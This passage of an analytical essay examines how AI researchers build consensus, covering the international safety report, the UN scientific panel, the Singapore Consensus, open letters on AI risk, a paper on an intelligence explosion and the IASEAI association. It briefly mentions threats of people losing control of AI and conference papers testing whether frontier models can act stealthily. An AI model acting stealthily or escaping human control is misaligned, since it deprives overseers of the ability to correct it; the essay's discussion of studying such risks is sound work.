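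The team made agreement easier in 2026 by covering fewer subjects. The 2025 edition had discussed bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, but the new one concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues say they want to complement broader assessments, such as the UN panel's. That is a sensible division of labour, but the document that safety researchers cite most now leaves out most of the subjects that AI ethics researchers study, so a government that reads only this report will learn about one side of the field.

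### The United Nations panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the broader scope, though it excludes military uses. The General Assembly created it without a vote in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The UN had selected them from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. No more than two members share a nationality.

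This time the United States asked for a vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no power to regulate, so the objection is to what the panel might lead to.

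Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the member nominated by Russia. Its representative said this person helps manage a leading state-owned bank, which could create a conflict of interest. The UN's biography of Andrei Neznamov describes him as a managing director at Sberbank and chair of Russia's AI ethics commission.

The UN calls the panel interdisciplinary. The biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* suggest that it is mostly a panel of computer scientists:

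| Main field, judging by the biography | Members |
|---|---|
| Computer science, AI, data science or engineering | 32 |
| Physics | 2 |
| Economics | 1 |
| Philosophy | 1 |
| Medicine | 1 |
| Social research (children's rights in digital settings) | 1 |
| Journalism | 1 |
| AI governance, with no discipline named | 1 |

The count is approximate. Several members of the largest group have biographies that describe work on AI without naming a discipline, and some of them study AI's effects on society. Aleksandra Korolova, who is in the same group, is a professor of both computer science and public affairs. Even so, the panel has only one economist and one philosopher, and no member's biography mentions being a lawyer. When the panel writes about liability or jobs, it will have to rely heavily on outside experts, whom it may consult informally.

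Governments have no formal way to change what the panel writes. The United Nations' *FAQ* says that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that these countries wanted governments to provide some guidance, while the Global North fiercely opposed any channel for political influence. The two sides couldn't agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution, which doesn't say how the panel should set its own rules. An assembly of all member states sets the IPCC's rules, but the AI panel's leaders have to work out for themselves how to set theirs.

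This makes the panel freer and much faster than the IPCC. Its members first met on 3 March and published a preliminary report on 1 July. At the United Nations briefing that day, co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, said they had written it in about a month and a half. But no government has committed itself to any part of the report, so a diplomat who dislikes a finding can dismiss it as the opinion of 40 people.

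The panel's main messages are similar to those of the safety report. According to the United Nations (2026), the panel found that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities, and it describes the same evidence dilemma. Bengio, who co-chairs this panel too, said in the same announcement that science cannot currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 20% can both accept this, because neither claims to have a guarantee. The statement therefore doesn't show how much the members' estimates might differ.

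Both co-chairs refused to recommend policies. When an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release, Bengio replied that this was not the panel's role and that recommendations would politicise its work and damage its ability to provide evidence. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, went further at the same briefing and told governments not to wait.

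### "No member is expected to endorse every single point"

In a disclaimer to its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the content as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

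Ressa described the report differently at the briefing. She said that forty scientists from different contexts build towards the centre rather than drift towards the most alarming claim, and that the result was "the minimum we all agree on". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, unless she meant the main findings and the disclaimer covers the details. Her account resembles Oppenheimer and colleagues' criticism, although she offered it as a reason to take the findings seriously. If the report gives only the minimum, governments should assume that some members are more worried than the text indicates.

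Some disclaimer was probably unavoidable. If each of 40 members independently had a 98% chance of accepting any given finding, all 40 would accept it only about 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰). A panel that required unanimity would then have to drop more than half of its findings, even though its members agreed about nearly everything. This disclaimer's weakness is that it covers the whole text, so readers can't tell which findings members doubted or how many members doubted each one.

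Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) make much the same complaint in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They say the report plays down disagreement, even though the panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. They want the panel to publish how it reaches conclusions, what counts as consensus and how it treats minority views. On the day the members were appointed, Britain had similarly urged them to agree on how to handle differences of opinion and to make their procedures public.

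Tucker and colleagues raise three other problems:

- The report names its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund), but not how much they gave or on what conditions. Members have to disclose their interests, but the report does not publish their declarations. Four of the 40 hold their main job at large American technology companies, by Oweke's count.
- The panel warns that developers assess their own systems, but relies on evidence from developers for many of its claims about capabilities.
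- Frontier AI and catastrophic risk get more space than the harms of existing systems, without any explanation of how the panel ranked its topics.

The last complaint is about emphasis, since the report also has chapters on human rights, child safety, education and jobs. It is still awkward, because the safety report narrowed its scope partly on the understanding that the UN panel would look at AI's broader effects. Tucker and colleagues don't question the panel members' integrity, and one of the critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Most of what they ask for could still appear before the first comprehensive report in 2027.

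Bengio leads both reports, and UN panel members Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers to the safety report. The reports' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

### Agreeing on what to study

The Singapore Consensus avoids many of these difficulties because it concerns research priorities. The organisers based the first draft on the *International AI Safety Report* and existing research agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI safety institute. More than 100 people from 11 countries then discussed it in Singapore on 26 April 2025, and the organisers revised it several times in response to comments. They tried to include the terms and topics that participants from academia, industry and civil society suggested, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*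 (2025).

Panel members can easily reach agreement by including each other's suggestions. A researcher who thinks a topic is unimportant loses little when it appears on a long list, and may get a favourite topic added in return. Their disagreements would become visible if they had to divide a fixed budget, because funding one topic would leave less money for the others.

The 2026 edition, which followed a meeting in May, goes somewhat further by sorting the priorities into seven policy areas and naming the most urgent research in each. For biological and chemical security, for example, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues want more uplift studies, filters that keep weapons-related material out of training data, and worldwide screening of synthetic DNA orders. They don't rank the seven areas.

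They also added a fourth part to the new version, on preparing society for failures and misuse, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The 2025 version's three parts covered assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it.

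The political range is unusually wide. The steering committee includes Stuart Russell and Dawn Song from Berkeley, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan from China, and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. The range of disciplines is narrower because the organisers limited the main report to technical research, excluding research on AI policy.

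Still, a government can use a list of technical priorities to see which problems mainly need something other than more research. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues consider the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images comparatively mature, and say the main obstacles are agreeing on common standards and getting companies to adopt existing tools. They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them. This comes close to recommending regulation, although the contributors say the document is not about policy.

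### Should a conference form the consensus?

Bommasani thinks AI researchers still lack an established process for forming a consensus, although the field has many ways to generate evidence and the safety report is a good way to synthesise it. He proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, should provide that process.

His case rests on legitimacy and credibility. A consensus process is legitimate if the participants are experts and other experts can easily take part, and NeurIPS drew over 16,000 people in 2024. It is credible if it rests on evidence and nobody has pressured the participants, and he thinks the conference's reputation would help persuade governments of this. He finds the alternatives weaker:

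- The safety report already takes over a hundred people many months, so adding another task would overload it.
- The international AI summits depend too much on politics. In 2023, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, spoke there about addressing the full range of AI risks. In 2025, her successor, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety.
- The new International Association for Safe and Ethical AI doesn't yet have a track record.

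Bommasani suggests starting with trials that need few resources. A standing working group could lead discussions throughout the year and report at the conference. A special track could include surveys of scientists' views and papers that explain why studies conflict. Organizers could also hold debates on disputed questions and poll researchers before and after the conference. A 2022 survey of language technology researchers about AGI, ethics and the influence of industry offers a precedent.

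This could work for his two example topics. The EU's AI Act requires some developers to test their models with protocols that reflect "the state of the art", but experts have not agreed on which tests qualify. They also disagree about using computing power to decide which models a law covers. Some accept such thresholds if legislators design them well, some think they are a poor guide to risk, and some would use them only alongside other measures. Researchers could make progress on both questions without first settling whether AI might cause human extinction.

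Bommasani expects two objections. The first is that NeurIPS is a place for science and should stay out of policy. He replies that researchers already submit work on AI policy there, and that he would restrict the process to questions that depend on scientific expertise. The second is that AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely at first, and that people can agree on how to reduce an uncertainty before they agree on the answer. As an example, he cites the broad agreement that the risks of open models should be judged by marginal risk. That agreement settles less than it seems to, though, because developers still choose different baselines.

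A more serious problem for a shared policy voice is who attends NeurIPS. Bommasani describes the conference as multidisciplinary, but he lists computer science, neuroscience, cognitive science and statistics, and leaves out law, economics and philosophy. The attendees may be well placed to judge whether a benchmark is valid, but how much testing a law should require also depends on costs and legal duties. Casper and colleagues' worry about industry influence applies here too, though Bommasani thinks NeurIPS could manage this influence much as it already handles conflicts of interest in peer review.

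He wrote the paper before the UN panel was formed and set the panel aside in a footnote, saying that its function was unclear and that President Trump's remarks to the UN in September 2025 might have put it in danger. The panel now exists despite American opposition, and it weakens his argument in two ways. The panel resembles the IPCC, his own model, more closely than a conference does, because it has an open call for members, working groups and a mandate from governments. He also warns that parallel efforts can fragment a consensus, and NeurIPS would now add another to the safety report, the UN panel and the Singapore process.

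The panel doesn't remove the need he identified, though. Its task is to synthesise existing research, and it claims consensus only among its own 40 members, so readers can't tell from its report whether the rest of the field agrees. NeurIPS could ask a few thousand researchers whether they accept a particular finding, and the panel could print the result beside the finding. For a finding about jobs, someone would have to ask economists instead.

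## What have open letters and joint statements achieved?

Scientific panels take months to agree on a text, so researchers who want governments to hear them sooner can write a short statement and collect signatures. The signatures show what researchers are willing to support in public, but they add no evidence about AI.

### How a list of names creates common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose 100 researchers are all worried about AI, but each would say so publicly only if at least 20 colleagues did the same. If each believes few others are worried, they all stay silent, and their silence seems to confirm this false belief. An anonymous poll would only partly help, because it wouldn't show that anyone was willing to be named.

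An organiser can collect names privately and publish them together, so that nobody has to be the first to sign publicly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, did this in March 2023 with an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) report in *Why They're Worried* that the institute had obtained signatures from hundreds of researchers and people in industry weeks before publishing the letter.

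According to its introduction, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, *Statement on AI Risk*, was partly meant to create common knowledge, so that experts who took the most severe risks seriously could see how many others did too. One false name would make readers doubt the rest, so it matters that the organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, as the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* reports.

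Common knowledge can also help competitors cooperate, though only in some situations. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate.

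Whether common knowledge is enough depends on what a company gains by racing while its rival slows down. Suppose each of two companies gets a payoff of 3 if both slow down, 1 if both race, and 0 if it slows down alone. If racing alone yields 2, each company would rather slow down as long as the other does, so knowing about each other's concern could solve much of the problem. If racing alone yields 4, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so someone has to enforce an agreement. The employees' request for new tools fits the second case best, though companies that merely distrusted each other would also want a way to check whether the other had slowed down.

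### Why people signed the pause letter

A published list shows who signed a letter, but not why. Struckman and Kupiec, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories.

Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, and one anonymous signatory hadn't read all of it. Benjamin Rosman, another computer scientist, said he had weighed it up and found that the sentiment matched his beliefs on average. Some wanted to give developers an excuse to be cautious, while others hoped to alert the public or make regulators act. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, told Struckman and Kupiec that "a thousand signatures won't make a difference"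 but that regulators would.

The study is a student paper that wasn't peer reviewed, and people with unusual reasons for signing may have been more willing to talk. But even a few such cases show that some signatories don't believe most of the text they signed. Vardi and Winfield also appear in Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*, which lists supporters of a 2025 call for international limits on AI.

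### Eight texts compared

Other joint texts since 2023 have had very different supporters. In 2024, 25 researchers published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in the journal *Science*. A 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep people in charge of AI, has the backing of teachers' and actors' unions, Christian leaders and consumer groups. Hundreds of economists and AI researchers signed "We Must Act Now" in July 2026. (Letters for and against a particular bill, such as California's SB 1047, are a different kind of text.)

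| Text | Organiser | Request | Disciplines or backgrounds | Who was absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | A six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Computer science, law, psychiatry, business | Geoffrey Hinton; heads of the leading AI companies |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Make reducing extinction risk a global priority | Computer science, philosophy, law, economics, climate science | Yann LeCun |
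| *Science* paper, May 2024 | Its authors | Spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety and ethical use; strengthen oversight | Computer science, law, history, psychology, public policy | LeCun; heads of the leading AI companies |
| Call for red lines, September 2025 | CeSIA, The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI | An international agreement on limits by the end of 2026 | Computer science, philosophy, law, economics, political science, physics | Heads of the leading American AI companies |
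| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | A ban, with two conditions for lifting it | Computer science, business, politics, the military | Heads of the leading AI companies |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, March 2026 | A coalition that includes the Future of Life Institute | Keep people in charge of AI | Unions, religious bodies, consumer and child-safety groups | Frontier AI companies |
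| "We Must Act Now", July 2026 | Four economists | Prepare for AI's economic effects and steer its development | Economics, computer science, history, business | Economists opposed to early intervention, such as John Cochrane |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Company employees | US support for tools to control the pace of automated AI development | Mostly AI research and engineering | People outside the companies, by design |

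Texts that ask for little can attract almost anyone, including the heads of companies that would have to change. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement, but they did not sign the pause letter or the proposed ban. A missing name is harder to interpret than a signature, though, because the person may have refused, overlooked the request or never received one.

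Adding up the signatures on different texts also counts some people several times. Yoshua Bengio supported at least five of the eight texts. A government that received all eight should therefore not treat them as similar conclusions reached by eight independent groups of experts.

### One sentence about extinction

Signatories of the 22-word extinction statement agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Techyes reports that the organisers trimmed the text to make it as widely acceptable as possible. The statement's introduction was more than twice as long, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

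Signatories from outside computer science include the Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the climate scientist Alan Robock and several philosophers. One of the philosophers, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, later worked with Bálint Gyevnár to study the divide between AI safety and AI ethics.

People who think that extinction is impossible, or that discussing it distracts from present harms, still have a good reason not to sign the sentence. Those who do sign don't commit themselves to any particular policy. A government that accepts the sentence could fund safety research, license developers or ban large training runs, and a chief executive who signed it can oppose any of these without contradicting the text.

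### Four sentences that both Bengio and LeCun signed

Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton for their work on AI, but LeCun did not join the other two in signing the extinction statement. In July 2026, both Bengio and LeCun signed "We Must Act Now". It has four sentences, which can be paraphrased like this:

1. AI may become far more powerful within ten years.
2. If so, it could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster.
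3. It could cause large-scale job losses but also major gains in living standards.
4. Economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand these changes and to steer AI so that it complements people and benefits society.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham as the organisers and reports more than 200 signatories at launch, including 16 Nobel laureates. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports that nearly 2,000 people had signed within days, from the left-leaning economist Paul Krugman to the conservative historian Niall Ferguson.

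The statement's first three sentences only describe what may or could happen. Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise productivity very little, could therefore sign alongside people who expect an economic revolution. He told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that job displacement of 10% within a decade is likely. He said he signed because AI development needs to shift away from replacing people. Korinek, by contrast, argued that AI may give societies only a few years to adapt. Bengio thought it "highly plausible" that AI would drastically transform economies (KSAT, 2026).

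Signing the same statement did not end the disagreement among economists. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists from a month earlier. Half of them expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth. Silicon Canals points out that the statement contains no employment forecast, timetable for AI capabilities or estimate of who would receive the gains. Fewer people would probably have signed it if it had included any of these.

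The economist John Cochrane mocked the step from "might" to "must". He thought policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. His objection suggests that the text commits its signatories to more than its cautious wording implies. An economist who thinks governments should leave the direction of AI to markets could accept the first three sentences but couldn't honestly sign the fourth.

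A cynic could also say that the statement asks little of AI companies. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, according to Lichtenberg (2026), and PYMNTS's *Tech Leaders and Economists Call for AI Guardrails to Protect Workers* counts ten signatories affiliated with Anthropic and six with OpenAI. Korinek was at Anthropic while on leave from the University of Virginia. Their support doesn't make the warning wrong, but it would be stronger evidence of willingness to accept limits if the statement had named a specific limit.

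### A ban that scientific consensus could lift

The superintelligence statement is also short, but it names a policy. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in", according to the wording quoted by Turning Point USA, a conservative campaign group. They include Bengio, Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser.

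The text doesn't explain how anyone would establish the consensus. Someone would first have to decide whose opinions count. A poll of machine-learning researchers would leave out the lawyers and economists who study whether people could keep control in practice. A government that chose its own panel could lift the ban by appointing optimists. If the rule required unanimity, one sceptic could prolong the ban indefinitely.

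The experts would also need a precise claim to judge, such as that the chance of losing control is below 1%, or below one in a million. AI Impacts' latest survey suggests that a rule requiring 90% of experts to put the chance of catastrophe below 1% would be far from satisfied today. In that survey, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of the worst outcomes, although the question wasn't about a particular proposal to build superintelligence.

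A ban could also slow the collection of evidence, since some tests of whether people can control a very capable system may require such a system. Researchers could still learn a lot from weaker systems, but they would eventually have to judge whether those results apply to one that nobody has built, which is the question they already disagree about most.

Leaving these questions open probably helped the organisers attract signatures. Someone who wants a permanent ban can expect the condition never to be met, while someone who wants a few years of extra safety research can expect it to be met soon. Similarly, the pause letter's main demand was that developers build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident" about their effects, without defining "we".

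### The paper on an intelligence explosion

In September 2026, 22 people published a much longer joint text, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The authors include Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Most work on AI or AI policy, but the philosopher Hilary Greaves, the legal scholar Christoph Winter and the economist Korinek also took part, so all four disciplines are represented. The company employees signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

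At least 12 of the 22 had already signed or co-written one of the eight texts in the table. One of them, Dawn Song, is listed under the University of California, Berkeley, although *Pacing the Frontier* had listed her as a vice-president at Meta two months earlier. If she still worked at Meta, readers need to know, because the paper recommends rules for AI companies.

The paper uses "intelligence explosion" to mean AI speeding up AI research so much that years of progress happen in months or less. AI systems would do more of the research and produce better AI systems, which would then do the research faster still. The paper focuses on software improvements because companies can put a better model to work almost immediately, whereas new chips and data centres take years.

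They estimate that this automated workforce could be equivalent to 20 million researchers. This is the roughly 10¹³ tokens (the pieces of text that models process) that OpenAI can generate a day, divided by the roughly 500,000 tokens that AI agents used on research tasks that ran for up to eight hours. They say the estimate could be about ten times too high or too low, and they assume that future expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as current ones.

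Adding researchers doesn't always speed up progress, because discoveries tend to get harder. The number *r* describes the balance between these two effects. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the growing workforce more than makes up for the increasing difficulty, and gradually slows if *r* is below 1. Central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9.

The authors use the averages behind these estimates to calculate how fast AI could improve after full automation. They assume that software quality first doubles in 4.5 months and that each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings would then take

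4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The result depends heavily on *r*. In a note, the authors give 90% credible intervals for the three estimates, and two of these include values below 1. If *r* were 0.8 and the first doubling still took 4.5 months, each later doubling would take about 15% longer than the one before, and the same nine doublings would take a little over six years.

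The paper describes other obstacles. Some research tasks may resist automation, and training a large model can take three months or more. Computing power could be the most serious limit. According to the paper, it is unclear whether experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow. If they do, the limited data available suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion. AI's contribution to research also has not yet reached the level needed to start one, according to the paper.

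Some claims are much firmer, including the forecast that AI is "on track to automate most AI R&D work within a few years". Part of the evidence comes from AI companies such as Anthropic, which reports that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Clark co-wrote another Anthropic report that the paper cites, so outsiders have good reason to want independent measurements.

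The authors warn that AI could advance faster than society can adapt, that people could lose control of it, and that a company or government could use it to escape normal checks on its power. They recommend that governments do three things:

- Find out how far companies have automated AI research, for instance through mandatory reports and independent auditors inside the companies.
- Develop ways to control the pace, such as safety requirements, limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and the ability to pause particular work in data centres.
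- Prepare for the effects, with emergency plans and safeguards on how governments themselves use AI.

The authors say policymakers "should consider" most of the specific measures. They set no limit on capabilities and don't call for a ban or an immediate pause. Hinton and Bengio had called for a prohibition on superintelligence, while Pachocki and Clark work for companies that are trying to automate AI research. They could all support better measurement, and they would all have reason to worry that a government could use such powers to slow every company except a favoured one, a danger the paper mentions.

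LeCun did not take part, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. The article doesn't say whether anyone invited him.

### Did governments act because of these texts?

Politicians have sometimes cited these statements directly. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act responded to the pause letter. They found parts of it too alarmist but shared its central concern, and called for a world summit on AI. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual speech to the Parliament and proposed a body for AI similar to the UN's climate panel.

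These responses show that politicians noticed the texts and found them useful, but not what those politicians would have done without the texts. Von der Leyen may already have wanted an international panel and quoted the scientists to back it, which would fit Haas's account of governments looking for support.

Government action that followed a statement may also have had other causes. The British government announced an AI safety summit in June 2023, about a week after the extinction statement, but in April it had already promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the pause letter. ChatGPT's sudden popularity probably made both the statements and the government action more likely.

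Later examples have the same problem. Guggenheim reported that US House Democrats were holding a listening session on AI policy the day after the launch of "We Must Act Now", but they had presumably arranged it before they saw the statement. The September paper recommends placing independent auditors inside AI companies. HotNews.ro notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had both already accepted independent evaluators after their own warnings about safety, so the paper didn't prompt those promises, though it may help turn them into law.

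None of the leading developers announced the six-month pause that the pause letter asked for, but the letter may still have had a smaller effect. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who signed it, thought it made it easier for companies to justify being cautious and that they had probably slowed down, though he told Struckman and Kupiec that it was impossible to know. The call for red lines will be easier to judge because its deadline is the end of 2026. Even if governments sign an agreement by then, showing that the call's signatories helped bring it about would require evidence from the negotiations, such as a draft that changed in response to the call.

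### Does hearing that experts agree change people's minds?

Statements may also influence governments indirectly, through public opinion, and Americans seemed receptive in 2023. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) describes a poll of 2,444 adults in which more people supported a pause in AI research than opposed one. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* estimates majority support for the extinction statement in every age group, but warns that people who agree with the statement may not support specific policies. Neither result shows whether experts' signatures persuaded anyone, since people may have held these opinions anyway.

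Climate researchers have run experiments to test how people respond when told that experts agree. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues told some of their 10,527 participants that nearly all climate scientists agree that people are causing climate change. The message raised participants' estimates of scientific agreement by about half a standard deviation. It strengthened their own beliefs about climate change by about a tenth of a standard deviation at most, and did not directly increase their support for public action.

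Researchers do not seem to have published a comparable experiment on AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which comes fairly close, surveyed people before and after a talk at Harvard University. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. The few self-described experts who changed their estimates all lowered them. But people had chosen to attend, and they heard arguments about AI risk, so the study can't isolate the effect of learning that experts agree.

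The subject of a statement may matter as much as who signs it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. If the aim is to create public pressure, "We Must Act Now" may therefore have a better subject than the extinction statement, although the study did not test the effect of who signs.

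The climate results may not carry over to AI, because climate scientists agree on the main cause of warming, while AI experts are divided about extinction risk. An honest message would have to say so, and that might reduce concern among people who had assumed nearly all experts were worried. A useful experiment could show one group the extinction statement alone, a second group the statement with its signatories, and a third group the statement with both its signatories and prominent experts who disagree. The third version would be closest to what people see in the news, where Hinton's warnings often appear next to LeCun's objections.

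## Which organisations try to speak for the field?

The signatories of an open letter have no agreed way to revise it after it is published, or to answer a government's questions about it. A standing organisation can do both if it has a way to work out what its members think. Most of the bodies that try to speak for AI researchers are only a few years old, and they differ in how they work this out.

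### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) comes closest to a learned society for the whole field. Its name includes both safety and ethics, the two communities that Roytburg and Miller studied. According to CDAC Network, a humanitarian group that has joined as an affiliate, IASEAI began after the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, when momentum towards cooperation on AI governance stalled. A steering committee chaired by the computer scientist Stuart Russell convened in May 2024, aiming to create a global civil-society voice for safe and ethical AI. The association became a non-profit that November and now has more than 2,000 members, as well as affiliated organisations from industry, universities and civil society.

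A Council develops the association's policies and advises on strategy. Helen McElhinney, the director of CDAC Network, was appointed to it. She sits on its community committee, whose other members include Margaret Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute. She will also chair a working group on people's right to know when AI systems shape decisions about them. Researchers in AI ethics therefore have a real role in the association, whatever the balance at its conferences.

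Surf Wiki's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI*, a copy of an encyclopaedia entry, lists a board of three (Russell, Mark Nitzberg and Amir Banifatemi) and a steering committee of 14. The committee includes Yoshua Bengio, the sociologist Alondra Nelson and the legal scholar Tino Cuéllar. Three of the 14 work at Microsoft or IBM, although one of them, Kate Crawford, also has a university post.

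The association held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, just before the French government's AI Action Summit. The conference ended with a ten-point call to action for lawmakers, researchers and civil society. The main requests were global cooperation, binding safety standards and more public money for research. Asking for binding standards goes well beyond stating concern, but someone would still have to decide what the standards contain and who enforces them.

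The association was three months old at the time, so its present members can hardly have authorised the call. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that attended, wrote in *IASEAI '25* (2025) that the conference mainly brought together people already committed to AI safety, and that the debate had to include people sceptical of regulation. Days later, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration at the government summit.

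The second conference took place at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris from 24 to 26 February 2026. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* puts attendance at more than 800 researchers from 65 countries. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* reports that Russell also presented the association at a session of the India AI Impact Summit, where he argued that AI's harms cross borders and therefore need global coordination.

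### Are lawyers, economists and philosophers there?

ICT4Peace, another organisation that attended in 2025, lists ten keynote speakers. Five were computer scientists, one was the economist Joseph Stiglitz, and none was a lawyer or a philosopher. Stiglitz questioned whether market forces alone could make AI serve society, according to SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025). Gillian Hadfield, who spoke on a panel, trained in both law and economics, but SRI's *The path to safe, ethical AI* calls her a professor of computer science, so it is hard to count disciplines by job title.

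The 2026 programme included some interdisciplinary work. *IASEAI‘2026 Conference*, from the German AI research centre DFKI, describes a workshop on human oversight of AI that two of the centre's researchers organised with Markus Langer, a psychologist, and Johann Laux, a legal scholar. They discussed how oversight differs from other kinds of human involvement, and what would make it effective under the EU's AI Act. These questions require legal as well as technical expertise, for example to decide whether an employee who never dares to press a stop button counts as oversight.

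Most of the philosophy appeared in engineering work. DFKI's researchers presented GRACE, a design for AI agents that separates moral judgement from practical decisions. One module uses logical rules learned from a person's feedback to work out which actions are permissible. A second lets the agent choose the most effective of those actions, and a third checks that the agent complies. The design leaves open whose feedback should count, a question that a moral philosopher would probably address first.

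The proceedings that IASEAI published in July 2026 contain 58 items. Of the 25 items considered here, judged only by their titles, one is plainly about law (legal protection by design in the AI Act) and none is plainly about economics or philosophy. Several are about governance, including a survey of Americans' attitudes to ways of governing AI and a review of 775 data centres outside the United States. The rest are mostly technical. They include both papers on bias and fairness and tests of whether frontier models can act stealthily, so the proceedings combine safety and ethics better than they bring in other disciplines.

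Titles give only a rough idea of the expertise within the association. It also has affiliates, such as the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford.

The proceedings also include a proposal for an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Publishing the proposal doesn't commit the association to it, but a journalist in a hurry could easily assume that it does.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

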